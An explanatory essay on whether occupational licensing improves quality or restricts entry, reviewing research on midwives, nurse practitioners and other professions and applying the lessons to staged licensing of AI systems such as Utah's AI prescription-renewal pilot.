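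## Whether occupational licensing improves quality or restricts entry

Graduated driving licences delay full driving privileges for most teenagers by a year or two, but nearly all eventually get them. An occupational licence can keep someone out of an occupation permanently, and even successful applicants may first need years of training. Research on occupational licensing is therefore a better guide to whether a licence can remove bad providers or improve the rest, and to the burdens it places on workers and customers.

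### A town full of electricians

Suppose a town has equal numbers of careful, average and careless electricians, and each can do one job a week.

| Electrician | Value of a job to the customer | Lowest price the electrician would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $200 | $150 |
| Average | $140 | $110 |
| Careless | $50 | $40 |

If customers could tell careful, average and careless electricians apart, all three kinds would find work, because every job is worth more than it costs. But the wiring is behind the wall, so customers will pay only the average value of a job, $130. The careful electricians won't work for that, so they leave. The average value then drops to $95, and the average electricians leave too. Only the careless ones remain, and they charge $50 at most. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars.

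A licence that kept out the careless electricians would bring back the others, because customers would then pay up to $170. The work would create $80 of value a week above its cost for every three electricians who started out in the town, compared with $10 when only the careless ones are working.

Hayne Leland showed in 1979 that minimum standards can help in markets like this, but he thought a profession that sets its own standard will tend to set it too high. Suppose the careful electricians run the licensing board and exclude the average electricians as well. The price rises to $200, and the careful electricians' profit rises from $20 to $50 a job. But half the customers now have no electrician, and the value the work creates falls from $80 to $50.

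In Carl Shapiro's 1986 model, a licence requires workers to invest in training. A trained electrician finds careful work easier, so training can improve the wiring even if nobody checks it. But customers have to pay for the training whether they want it or not. If the training adds $20 to the price of a job, a family rewiring a house might value the extra safety at $60 and gain $40, while someone who only wants a new light switch might value it at $5 and lose $15.

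Even a licence that works as its supporters hope should reduce entry and raise pay, as Law and Kim (2004) point out in *Specialization and Regulation*. Economists nonetheless often cite both effects as evidence that a profession has captured its regulator. Quality is a better test, though it is much harder to measure than pay. It should improve if the licence solves Akerlof's problem, but not if the licence's main purpose is to limit competition.

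### Midwives and doctors

The best evidence that a licence can improve quality comes from American midwives, who attended about 40% of births before the First World War. In 1900, most states let anyone work as a midwife. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses records of deaths in pregnancy and childbirth from 1900 to 1940. It compares death rates in 18 states before and after they began to license midwives, and uses the other states to allow for national trends.

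Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. Maternal deaths averaged 648 per 100,000 births over the period, so this was a reduction of more than 40 per 100,000. If the whole reduction was among women who used a midwife, their death rate fell by about 18%.

States might have begun licensing midwives just as people were learning about germs, which would have saved lives anyway. To check this, Anderson and colleagues looked at deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, which better hygiene should also have reduced. Neither changed noticeably when a state began licensing midwives, and maternal deaths had not started to fall faster in the years before the law.

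The requirements for midwives were often modest. In eight of the 18 states, a midwife could get a licence after basic lessons from a public health nurse or a county health officer. Mississippi had no exam and judged applicants on criteria such as cleanliness and a reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. South Carolina mostly taught midwives what not to do. Even the lightest requirements reduced deaths by about 5%. The effect looked larger in states that required a diploma from a school of midwifery, but the difference could have been due to chance.

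Under midwife licensing laws, deaths from puerperal fever, an infection that birth attendants could carry on their hands, fell by about 8%. Other maternal deaths fell by about 7%, perhaps because midwives had learned to recognise danger signs and send for a doctor. The reduction was clearest in towns and cities, where officials seem to have enforced the laws more strictly.

Licensing doesn't seem to have caused a shortage of midwives. The number of women who gave midwifery as their occupation in the census stayed about the same or rose slightly, although this count probably misses most of the untrained neighbours who helped at one or two births a year.

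States may not have needed a licence to get these results. They could have offered the same lessons without banning anyone, and North Carolina required midwives to wash their hands long before it licensed them in 1935. But the licence gave midwives a strong reason to attend the lessons. The study measures the effect of the lessons and the ban together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

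The history is also a reason not to judge a licence by who asked for it. The midwifery laws saved lives, even though the doctors who led the campaign against midwives had at least partly selfish motives. Some wanted to abolish midwifery altogether, although studies at the time found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives.

Law and Kim looked at a wider range of eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians, between 1880 and 1930. Licensing reduced entry in only four: architecture, dentistry, medicine and veterinary medicine. For medicine, they also counted how many of seven requirements each state had, such as an exam, a four-year degree or an internship. States with more requirements had fewer deaths among infants and mothers and from appendicitis, but not from cancer, which even the best doctors could do little about.

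This is roughly what we would expect if licensing produced better doctors, but the evidence is weaker than for midwives. Deaths from diabetes did not fall significantly, even though doctors had insulin from 1922. Anderson and colleagues also note that Law and Kim had figures on maternal deaths for only two years, 1920 and 1930, so something else that changed in those states could explain the result.

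Malpractice cases in the appeal courts became more common as medical licensing got stricter. Law and Kim suggest that licensing gave the courts a clearer standard of care, so patients found it easier to show that a doctor had fallen short of it. If so, licensing can make liability work better, and a government can use both.

### Home repairs, taxis and accountants

Most studies of recent licensing find much smaller gains, or none. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) examines an online marketplace where people hire professionals for home improvements. The data covered more than a million requests from 2015, according to JLC's *Research*. The website started displaying licences at different times for different professionals, so the researchers could measure the effect on customers' choices. It was small compared with the effect of reviews and prices.

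Customers may ignore licences that still protect them, so Farronato and colleagues also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser rules. Where the rules were stricter, they found less competition and higher prices, but customers did not leave better reviews and were no more likely to use the website again.

Reviews are a poor measure of dangers that customers can't see. Someone might give five stars to a friendly electrician who left a fire hazard behind the wall. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem by using sensor data on driving as well as passengers' ratings. Uber sends drivers who are close by, so whether a passenger gets a licensed one is largely a matter of luck.

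Hall and colleagues compared Uber trips in New York City with those in New Jersey, and looked at what happened after Houston loosened its licensing rules. They found no consistent evidence that licences improved ratings or driving. In Houston, the new drivers differed a lot in age and experience from the previously licensed ones, but drove just as well and got similar ratings. This suggests that a city licence adds little to Uber's own checks on drivers, not that such checks are useless.

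*The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine, 2026) is the broadest recent study, covering 15 million American businesses in 38 occupations. It found that counties had fewer businesses per person where an occupation needed a licence. Those businesses had more employees on average, and fewer people were self-employed. Customers' ratings were generally no higher, and in some occupations lower. These are correlations, so other differences between states might explain some of them.

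Accountants are a useful case because their licensing rules changed substantially and on known dates. At different times, states raised the education required to become a certified public accountant from 120 credit hours to 150, in effect adding a fifth year of university. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios 2021) found that fewer people entered the profession afterwards, and that the rule deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones. Those who qualified under it did no better than other accountants on labour-market measures of quality, wrote about as well, and left public accounting at similar rates.

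The extra year seems to have screened people partly by how much money they had. *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (Sutherland, 2023) reports that the fall in entry was 13% greater among minority candidates than among others, and traces the difference to family income and financial aid. According to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants?*, at least half the states have since been creating routes that require less education, for example by accepting work experience instead.

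The results for teachers are better. *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, by Larsen, Ju and colleagues, used changes in state rules between 1991 and 2007 and found that stricter rules raised the quality of the weakest secondary school teachers without significantly lowering quality in districts with many poor or minority pupils. According to SIEPR's *Teacher Licensing Laws Keep Out Least Qualified Teachers*, most of the effect came from rules that required extra courses in subjects like mathematics and English. But the study measured a teacher's quality by how selective their college was, and a law can bring more graduates of selective colleges into classrooms without pupils learning more.

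Evidence from other studies is also mixed. Anderson and colleagues describe one which found that Air Force recruits from states with strict rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than recruits from other states, although strict rules seemed to make basic dental work more expensive. In another study they describe, child care regulation reduced the number of centres but improved the quality of those that remained.

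The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, has collected studies of licensing and quality dating back to the 1970s. Its *Prior Research Findings* reports that most found either a mixed relationship or none. The source warrants a little suspicion, but its *Appendix C* also lists results that favour licensing, such as one on complaints about estate agents.

Morris Kleiner, who has probably done more research on occupational licensing than anyone, is similarly critical of it. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, quotes his conclusion that licensing imposes "net costs on society with little improvement to service quality, health, and safety".

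### Fewer workers and higher prices

Researchers agree more about pay. Anderson and colleagues cite estimates that licensed workers earn 11% to 18% more than unlicensed ones, about the same premium that union members earn over non-members. Some of that gap may reflect differences in ability rather than the licence. *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* instead examined changes in the rules between 2017 and 2022, and found that a 10% increase in restrictions led to 3.3% higher hourly wages.

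Licensing also reduces the number of people who do the work. Blair and Chung's *How Much of a Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* describes its estimates as similar to Kleiner's finding that partially licensed occupations grow 20% less than unlicensed ones. It also cites research finding that state licences reduced movement between states by 36%, while national licences did not reduce it. An American who moves to another state may need a new licence for the same job, so some of the harm comes from having 50 separate systems.

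Higher prices and fewer workers don't prove that a licence does more harm than good, because customers might be getting a better service. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) gives a way to weigh these effects against each other. Its main idea, that the change in employment shows whether a licence does more good than harm, appeared earlier in *Occupational Licensing, Human Capital, and Labor Supply* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2018).

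Suppose a licence requires training that costs a worker the equivalent of $5 for every hour of work over a career. If the training makes an hour's work worth $8 more to customers, they will pay enough extra to cover it, more people will want the job, and the occupation will grow. If customers value the improvement at only $2, they won't pay enough to cover the training, so some workers will choose other jobs, some customers will stop buying, and the occupation will shrink. Changes in wages then help to show how workers and customers share the gain or loss.

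Kleiner and Soltas studied occupations that some states license and others don't. They found that licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment. They estimate that it lowered the total benefit that workers and customers get from an occupation by 12% on average, with workers bearing 70% of the loss. Customers valued the improvement in quality at about 80% of the increase in price, and higher wages repaid workers about 60% of the cost of the required training.

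Professions often lobby for licences even though workers lose more than customers do. People who already have a licence can gain from higher pay without meeting the new requirements, while later entrants have to pay for the training.

The Minneapolis Fed's *The Negative Value of a Job License* points out that this method reveals little about jobs that every state licenses, such as medicine and law, because there are no unlicensed states to compare them with. The method also assumes that customers notice when the service gets better. A mother in 1910 couldn't see whether her midwife's hands carried an infection, so she wouldn't necessarily have paid more for clean ones, and a licence that saved her life might have looked worthless by this measure.

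A few researchers dispute the usual findings on entry and pay. Work in Progress' *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages* (2017) reports that licensing makes occupations easier to enter. This could happen if a published list of requirements helps people who don't know anyone in the trade. Deyo, Kleiner and Timmons (2018), in *A Response to "New Closed Shop"*, replied that studies have generally found lower employment and higher wages and prices. They are probably right about the typical modern licence, but Law and Kim's results for the early laws suggest that a licence needn't reduce entry.

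A licence can increase supply when it legalises a service. Kiser found that, between 1989 and 2021, home births rose by 20% to 30% after states began to license midwives who weren't nurses, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. These licences gave families more choice, which the early midwifery laws had reduced.

American medicine may be the most costly case of restricted entry, though it is hard to measure. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) quotes a recent review by Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson. The US population grew by 50% between 1980 and 2025, but first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by only 34%. There are now 2.3 applicants for every place. The US has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Other OECD countries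 license doctors too, so licensing alone can't explain the gap, and the number of training places also matters.

Countries also differ a lot in how many jobs they license, so there are evidently many other ways to ensure decent work. The typical country licenses about a quarter of its workers, according to the Cato Institute's *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, which summarises a survey of 44 countries by Jonathan Hartley and Kleiner. Conversable Economist notes that the US licenses more than Sweden, France, Italy or the UK but less than Germany or Japan, and finds no clear tendency for richer countries to license more.

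### Why midwives and not dentists

Four conditions explain most of the differences between these results. The first is how bad the worst providers were before the law. Some midwives in 1900 had no training at all, so a few lessons could save lives. In the study that compared strict and loose rules for dentists, every dentist had already met some standard. Anderson and colleagues make the same distinction and find little evidence that tightening an existing licence improves health.

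| Occupation | What changed | How well customers could judge | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwives | First licence, often with only basic lessons | Badly | 7% to 8% fewer maternal deaths |
| Dentists | Stricter rules | Badly | Recruits' teeth no healthier |
| Home services | Stricter rules | Fairly well, from reviews | No better reviews |
| Uber drivers | City licence | Fairly well, from ratings | No consistent improvement |
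| Accountants | An extra year of study | Fairly well, since many work for firms | No difference in careers |
| Teachers | More courses before entry | Partly | Fewer from the least selective colleges |

The second condition is whether customers have some other way to judge quality. Farronato and colleagues found some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes, so a licence should matter less where reviews are good. Law and Kim make a related point about engineers, who mostly work for firms that can judge their work. Consumers usually judge a barber after the haircut, but the harm from a bad haircut is temporary. Difficulty judging quality isn't enough for licensing to help, because patients find it hard to judge a filling and stricter rules for dentists still made no difference.

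The requirement must also measure a skill that matters. Clean hands prevent puerperal fever, so midwives who learned to wash them made deliveries safer. An accountant with 30 extra university credit hours may be no better at spotting false accounts. The number of hours or pages a licence requires is therefore a poor guide to how much good it does.

Finally, the effect of licensing on quality depends on what customers do when they can no longer find or afford a provider. Suppose professional electricians leave a dangerous fault in 2% of jobs, and a licence cuts this to 1%. But it also raises prices, so some people do their own wiring and leave a dangerous fault 12% of the time. If 5% of customers switch, faults fall to about 1.6% of all jobs. If 15% switch, faults rise to about 2.7%, even though professionals leave fewer of them. The licence increases the overall fault rate if more than about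 9% of customers switch.

Most studies of quality cover only the customers who still get served, so they would miss the effects on those who don't. The midwifery study avoids this problem by counting all maternal deaths in a state, including those of women who gave birth with an untrained neighbour or alone.

### What to expect for AI agents

An AI licence should do the most good where no licence existed before and where it removes systems that nobody has properly tested. Suppose a careless start-up's bill-paying agent pays 5% of forged invoices, while a decent agent pays 0.4%. A test that moved the start-up's customers to the decent agent would prevent 460 wrong payments for every 10,000 forged invoices. A stricter standard that cut the rate from 0.4% to 0.2% would prevent another 20. The stricter standard might still be worth it if the losses were large, but a regulator should expect much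 less from it.

If nearly all companies already test their agents well, even the first licence won't achieve much. A regulator could check this before passing a law by buying access to the agents on sale and running the same test on each. If the worst agent did almost as well as the best, the case for a licence would be weak.

Customer reviews will work well for some AI agents and hardly at all for others. Someone who asks an agent to plan a holiday can soon tell whether the hotel exists and is any good, so a licence would mainly add cost. But an agent that sends one payment in 20,000 to the wrong account would get excellent reviews, and so would one that makes this mistake ten times as often. A household that pays ten bills a month would see a mistake about once every 167 years with the first agent and about once every 17 years with the second.

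The bank sees enough payments to measure the difference, and it could publish each agent's error rate, which might help customers choose a payment agent as reviews help them choose a plumber. A licence would be more useful where nobody learns the outcome, such as when a medical system misses a slow-developing disease in a patient who never comes back.

Reviews don't protect third parties either, such as the staff of an employer whose cheap payroll agent sometimes underpays them. The method Kleiner and Soltas use would also miss this harm, because the employer has no reason to pay more for an agent that underpays staff less often. So a small or shrinking market for licensed agents wouldn't prove that the licence had failed.

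The midwifery laws suggest what a good AI licence should test. Midwives learned a few specific things that prevented deaths, including when to stop and call a doctor. The test for a medical AI system should likewise include cases it ought to hand over to a human, and the system should fail if it tries to treat them. A rule that developers must spend 1,000 hours on safety reviews or submit a 300-page report would be the equivalent of the accountants' extra year. Large companies would comply easily, and we would learn little about whether their agents were safe.

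The evidence on shortages applies poorly to AI. If a state licenses fewer doctors, some patients have to wait, because each doctor can see only so many people. One licensed AI agent can serve a whole country if there are enough computers to run it. Licensing AI is therefore more likely to raise prices and reduce variety than to cause long waits.

The cost of a licence is also spread differently for AI. Every new accountant has to pay for a fifth year of study, but a company has to get its agent through the test only once per version. If the test costs $2 million, that is $2 per customer for an agent with a million customers. For an agent with 1,000 customers, perhaps one that handles invoices for sheep farmers, it is $2,000 per customer, and the company will probably give up. The benefits of required improvements are also spread more widely. A fix that an AI agent needs to pass the test reaches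 every customer, whereas making one midwife wash her hands helps only her patients. Shapiro's argument for forced investment may therefore be stronger for AI than for people.

People who can't use a licensed system will often have an easy substitute. If a state refuses to license a specialised medical system, some patients will see a doctor, but others will describe their symptoms to a general chatbot, much as the electricians' former customers did their own wiring. A regulator that counts only the mistakes of licensed systems might miss an overall increase in harm. To detect it, the regulator would need hospital or death records for everyone with the condition, including those who never used a licensed system.

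## What happens when the law licenses single tasks

An occupational licence lets someone enter an occupation, and scope-of-practice laws set which tasks they may do and whether they need supervision. In Missouri, for example, a physician must supervise every birth, while a mother in Nevada can choose to have only a nurse-midwife, according to a summary of doctoral research from the NBER, an American economics institute.

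Much of the research concerns nurse practitioners, who are registered nurses with a graduate degree. They can diagnose illnesses, order tests and prescribe drugs. KFF's *Total Number of Nurse Practitioners* (2026) counts 375,650 of them in the US. *State Practice Environment* (2026), published by their professional association, AANP, sorts states into three groups. Full-practice states let nurse practitioners diagnose and prescribe on their own authority. Reduced-practice states require them to have a career-long agreement with another health provider, or limit where they can do certain tasks. Restricted-practice states require another provider to supervise, delegate or manage their work throughout their careers. Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026) lists 27 states and Washington, D.C. as full practice.

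These rules resemble a capability licence more than a licence to enter a profession does. A nurse practitioner who moves from Texas to Arizona has the same skills but no longer needs supervision. Only their autonomy has changed, so researchers can compare states to estimate its effect. Some states grant autonomy in stages. Colorado first required 3,600 hours of mentorship, according to *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn, 2025).

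A nurse practitioner's autonomy can be as hard to classify as an AI agent's. Becker's list, which uses the association's categories, puts Virginia among the restricted states. Ahn counts it as full practice from 2018, because experienced nurse practitioners there can work without a written agreement. Two researchers studying the same reform could therefore disagree about whether the state had adopted full practice.

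### When states dropped supervision

Supervision rules most clearly affect prices and pay. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) used insurance claims and found that stricter rules raised the price of a well-child visit, a routine check-up, by 3% to 16%. Where nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and physicians earned less, which suggests that the two compete for some of the same work. Kleiner and colleagues found no evidence that the rules affected outcomes connected to quality or safety.

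The results for births are similar. *Competitive Effects of Scope of Practice Restrictions* (Markowitz et al., 2017) found that restrictions on nurse-midwives did not improve or worsen health outcomes, but that states without them had fewer induced labours and Caesarean sections. Many midwives in 1900 had no formal training, but today's nurse-midwives have it whether or not a physician supervises them, so a supervision rule has less room to improve care than the early midwifery laws had.

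There is weaker evidence that independence helps women get care sooner. *Expanding Certified Nurse Midwife Practice Authority* (Ghosh, Plemmons and Choudhury, 2026) reports that women in states with full practice authority have their first prenatal visit about two days earlier. The Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, published the brief. The gap is small, and other differences between the states might explain it.

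Traczynski and Udalova (2018), in *Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes*, found larger benefits in primary care by comparing states that gave nurse practitioners independence at different times. After the change, people had more routine check-ups and better care, and patients with conditions that primary care can manage used emergency rooms less. An earlier conference abstract with the same title attributes the gains mainly to less time spent on supervision, appointments that were easier to get and shorter journeys, not to an increase in the number of providers.

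*Who Benefits When Nurse Practitioners Gain Independence?* (Ahn, 2026) uses the same national survey of patients to study reforms between 2010 and 2019, and its results are less encouraging. It reports that after the reforms, patients with three or more chronic conditions made 0.29 more visits a year to nurse practitioners, an increase of 46%, and slightly fewer to primary care physicians. Healthier patients did not significantly change whom they saw. Doctors and nurses also diagnosed more chronic disease. Among people with fewer existing conditions, the chance of a new diagnosis of high blood pressure rose by 3.4 percentage points.

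Ahn found no improvement in health, although more diagnoses should help if people really had the diseases. Scores for physical health fell slightly, by too little to matter clinically, and the sickest patients went to emergency rooms a little more often. We can't tell from the survey whether nurse practitioners found real disease that will take years to treat, diagnosed too much, or treated real disease badly.

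This is hard to reconcile with Traczynski and Udalova's finding on emergency rooms. The findings may differ because the effect depends on where the reform happens. By Ahn's count, the states that had granted independence before 2006 include Alaska, Montana and Wyoming, where a doctor can be a long drive away. The later reforms she studied include those in Connecticut, Maryland and New York, where more patients probably already had a doctor.

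### Patients who got whoever was on duty

Another kind of study tests whether patients do worse with a nurse practitioner than with a physician. In December 2016, the US Veterans Health Administration let its nurse practitioners work without supervision in every state. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) examines 1.1 million visits to 44 of the agency's emergency departments over the next three years. Physicians train for about twice as long as nurse practitioners and earn about twice as much.

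Nurse practitioners tended to get younger and healthier patients than physicians did, so a simple comparison misleadingly favours them. Their patients left after an average of 120 minutes, against 175 for physicians' patients, and cost $813 instead of $978.

Chan and Chen avoided this problem by using the staff rota. Emergency departments set their rotas months ahead, and when patients fall ill doesn't depend on who is working. So the study compares people who came to the same department at similar times, such as Tuesday mornings, but on days when different numbers of nurse practitioners were on duty. With more of them on duty, a patient was more likely to see one, for reasons unrelated to the patient's health. Patients' ages, illnesses and vital signs were about the same however many nurse practitioners were working.

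Suppose that on days with one extra nurse practitioner, 20 more patients in every 100 see a nurse practitioner, and the average stay for all 100 is 3.6 minutes longer. That adds up to 360 extra minutes. If the other 80 patients' care hasn't changed, the 20 who switched must have stayed an average of 18 minutes longer.

The method would fail if nurse practitioners slowed down the physicians, for instance by asking them for help. To check, Chan and Chen looked at patients who arrived between 5 and 8 a.m., before nurse practitioners usually started work. These patients were often still there when the nurse practitioners came in, but the presence of nurse practitioners made no detectable difference to them.

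The table shows the estimated effect of seeing a nurse practitioner instead of a physician. A preventable hospital stay is one for a condition that good earlier care can often control.

| Patients | Time in the department | Cost of emergency care | Preventable hospital stays within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11% longer | 7% higher | 0.25 percentage points higher |
| Quarter with the most other illnesses | 28% longer | 12% higher | No significant change |
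| Those with the deadliest diagnoses | 99% longer | 25% higher | 3 percentage points lower |

The 0.25 percentage point rise for all patients is 20% of the average rate. Chan and Chen found no significant difference in deaths within 30 days, but the estimate is imprecise. About 1.2% of patients died, and the estimate's range runs from 0.34 percentage points fewer deaths to 0.11 more.

The extra preventable hospital stays were among the less complex patients. Chan told the American Medical Association that the gap between the professions is smaller for these patients (Smith, in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*), which is true of time and cost but not of preventable stays. Nurse practitioners kept the most severely ill patients for much longer and admitted far more of them, which may have protected those patients. They may have been more likely to miss something in patients who seemed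 less ill.

The main sample included only 156 nurse practitioners, but the results were similar in a wider sample of 491. Individuals also differed far more than the two professions did. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be less costly than a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time, counting the cost of later preventable hospital stays. A rule based only on job titles therefore restricts many nurse practitioners who do better than some of the physicians it allows to work alone.

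### Extra care or replacement care

Both kinds of study can be right because they answer different questions, as Chan points out in the interview. A study of state laws counts everyone in the state, including people who would otherwise have waited months for an appointment or seen nobody. Chan and Chen studied emergency department patients, all of whom saw either a physician or a nurse practitioner, so they measured the effect of replacing one with the other and would have missed most of the benefit of extra care.

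They also didn't measure the effect of supervision, because they compared unsupervised nurse practitioners with physicians rather than with supervised nurse practitioners. So we can't conclude that a supervision rule would have prevented the extra hospital stays.

Replacing a physician may also do less harm outside an emergency department. The Cato Institute describes a study of 806,434 veterans whose primary care physician had left. Those reassigned to nurse practitioners had similar costs and outcomes to those reassigned to another physician, and fewer hospital stays.

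A rough calculation shows how much the effect of a wider scope of practice can depend on the care patients would otherwise get. Suppose 1.25% of patients who see a physician later have a preventable hospital stay, compared with 1.5% of those who see a nurse practitioner, which is about the gap Chan and Chen found. Suppose also that the rate is 5% for people who get no care, a number invented for this example. Finally, suppose a wider scope of practice leads 1,000 patients to see a nurse practitioner.

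| Place | Would have seen nobody | Would have seen a physician | Net change in hospital stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote county | 200 | 800 | 5 fewer |
| City | 20 | 980 | About 2 more |

The nurse practitioners are equally good in both places. With these numbers, the reform reduces hospital stays if more than about 7% of the patients would otherwise have gone without care.

Costs also depend on whether nurse practitioners replace physicians or work alongside them. Chan and Chen estimate that moving a quarter of the veterans' emergency patients from physicians to nurse practitioners would cost $129 million a year, even after savings on wages. Moving only the least complex quarter would cost $29 million. They accept that adding nurse practitioners to the existing physicians may still be worthwhile where patients face long waits. They didn't measure how much patients gain from shorter waits,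 which Chan says researchers should study next.

### What an AI system would replace

The same AI licence could likewise help in one place and do harm in another. A system that is slightly worse than a doctor at managing high blood pressure would still help someone who has no doctor, but it would leave a patient worse off if their clinic used it to avoid hiring one. An examiner who tests only the system can't distinguish between these cases, so the regulator also has to find out what its users would otherwise do.

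This makes it easier to defend the exception in the Cicero Institute's model bill that lets a company exceed its cap for "high-need" patients. Patients who can't otherwise see a clinician soon have the most to gain from an imperfect system. But the exception also covers people with several chronic conditions, many of whom already have a doctor. In Ahn's study, such patients replaced some physician visits with visits to nurse practitioners. A better exception would depend on how long the patient would otherwise wait for care, not on how ill the patient is.

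The bill-paying agent's licence has a similar problem. Its entry test compares the agent with experienced clerks, but few households employ a clerk. An agent that pays more forged invoices than a clerk might still pay fewer than a tired parent would. The later test, which compares losses with those of similar customers who pay their own bills, is closer to the choice households face. Clerks would be the right comparison for a company planning to replace its accounts department.

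A regulator could run both kinds of study for AI, and more easily than researchers could for nurse practitioners. Where patients can see either a clinician or the AI system, the regulator could randomly assign willing patients to one or the other to measure the effect of replacing the clinician. It could also introduce the system in different counties on different dates and count hospital stays among all residents, whether or not they used it. Based on the first study alone, the regulator might reject a system that helps many people who had no care. The second could show an overall benefit even if the system harmed patients who already had a good doctor.

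The alternative can also change after the regulator grants the licence. A clinic might start by using the AI system for patients it has no time to see, then leave a post empty when a doctor retires. The system would then be replacing a doctor instead of adding to the care available, even if neither it nor its licence had changed. The regulator would need to repeat the comparison every few years.

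### Who benefits from supervision

Physicians earn less when nurse practitioners work independently, so they have a financial reason to defend supervision even where patients don't need it. Nurse practitioners have an equally clear reason to oppose it. Either side could still be right about safety, but these interests are a good reason to ask both for evidence.

Governments have financial aims too. In AONL's *Rural Health Transformation program may lead to more full-practice authority states*, the president of the nurse practitioners' association says that states could get more money from a $50 billion federal programme if they allowed full practice. About two-thirds of rural Medicare patients get primary care from a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant, so the extra care is most likely to be worth having in rural areas. But a law changed to get the money would also apply in cities.

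Ahn mentions several forms of supervision, including on-site supervision by a physician, physician review of patients' charts, and written protocols listing the conditions a nurse practitioner may treat. A physician on site can stop a mistake, while reviewing the chart later can only help prevent the next one. Both take time the physician could spend with patients.

It may make sense to supervise people only until they gain experience. Chan and Chen found smaller gaps in time and cost among providers who had treated more patients, though the gap in preventable hospital stays was no smaller. An AI system may not improve with experience, so the choice to supervise it should depend more on how often the supervisor improves its decisions.

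Suppose a doctor must approve every decision by the blood-pressure system, at a cost of $10 each. In 1,000 cases, the doctor changes five decisions, four for the better and one for the worse. The rule has prevented a net three errors for $10,000, or about $3,300 each. That is worth paying if each error would have caused a stroke, but not if it would only have led to a second phone call. A licence could require the company to record these changes and have an outside doctor, who should not be paid for the approvals, judge a sample of them. Supervision would end once it no longer prevented enough serious errors to justify its cost.

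## The first staged permissions for AI: prescribing in Utah and driverless cars

Utah has begun to reduce doctors' supervision of AI systems in stages, somewhat as Colorado did for nurse practitioners. California has taken a similar approach to safety drivers in self-driving cars. These schemes are the closest yet to graduated licences for AI, and California's has run long enough that regulators have already had to withdraw a permission.

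### What Utah grants

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024. It runs a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products for a limited time under relaxed rules. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can relax a rule only if the head of the agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, also signs the agreement. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by up to 12 months each time.

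The agreement works like a licence, because the company couldn't lawfully do the job without it and the state can refuse, limit or end it. The office calls it "regulatory mitigation" and insists that it is not a licence. Each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, so it combines a capability licence with a deployment licence. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

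The first medical agreement went to Doctronic, a start-up that offers an AI health assistant. Both sides signed it in October 2025, and the state announced the service in January 2026. The state still publishes the signed text as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The agreement lists the rules that the Division will not enforce. The Division will not pursue Doctronic for unlawful conduct when the AI authorises a renewal. It also waives some telehealth rules, including the duty to give patients their medical records. It will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal the AI authorised, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.

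That last promise is hard to reconcile with the office's statement in its FAQ that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". Patients still have the right to sue, and the company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks that the name matches, then looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that shares prescription records. If the dose has changed, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks what the medicine is for and whether it works, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system.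 The pharmacist can refer any renewal to a Doctronic doctor, and the patient can ask for a human at any point. The service costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

The list has about 190 medicines, from vitamin C to blood thinners. It excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances, which the law restricts because of the risk of abuse. The AI may not start a new medicine or change a dose.

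In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said the list also excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also proposed that Doctronic have a recent blood test on file for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, and current laboratory results for those taking certain blood thinners. So the exclusion was less strict than it sounded. The office has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from the list.

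Under the original agreement, doctors would check the first 250 patients' renewals before they reached a pharmacy, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then a sample of 5% to 10% each month. The office later changed the first threshold to 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines. This was sensible, because 250 easy renewals of blood-pressure pills could otherwise have ended the advance checks on blood thinners too. Moving to the second stage also requires the office's approval. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a check on only 10% of cases, which would be much lighter than the agreement requires.

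The agreement has two weaknesses as a graduated licence. It lists things for Doctronic to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. It also provides for regular updates to the system but does not restart the count of 250 after an update. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. If it does, the doctors will have checked an earlier version that approved fewer renewals.

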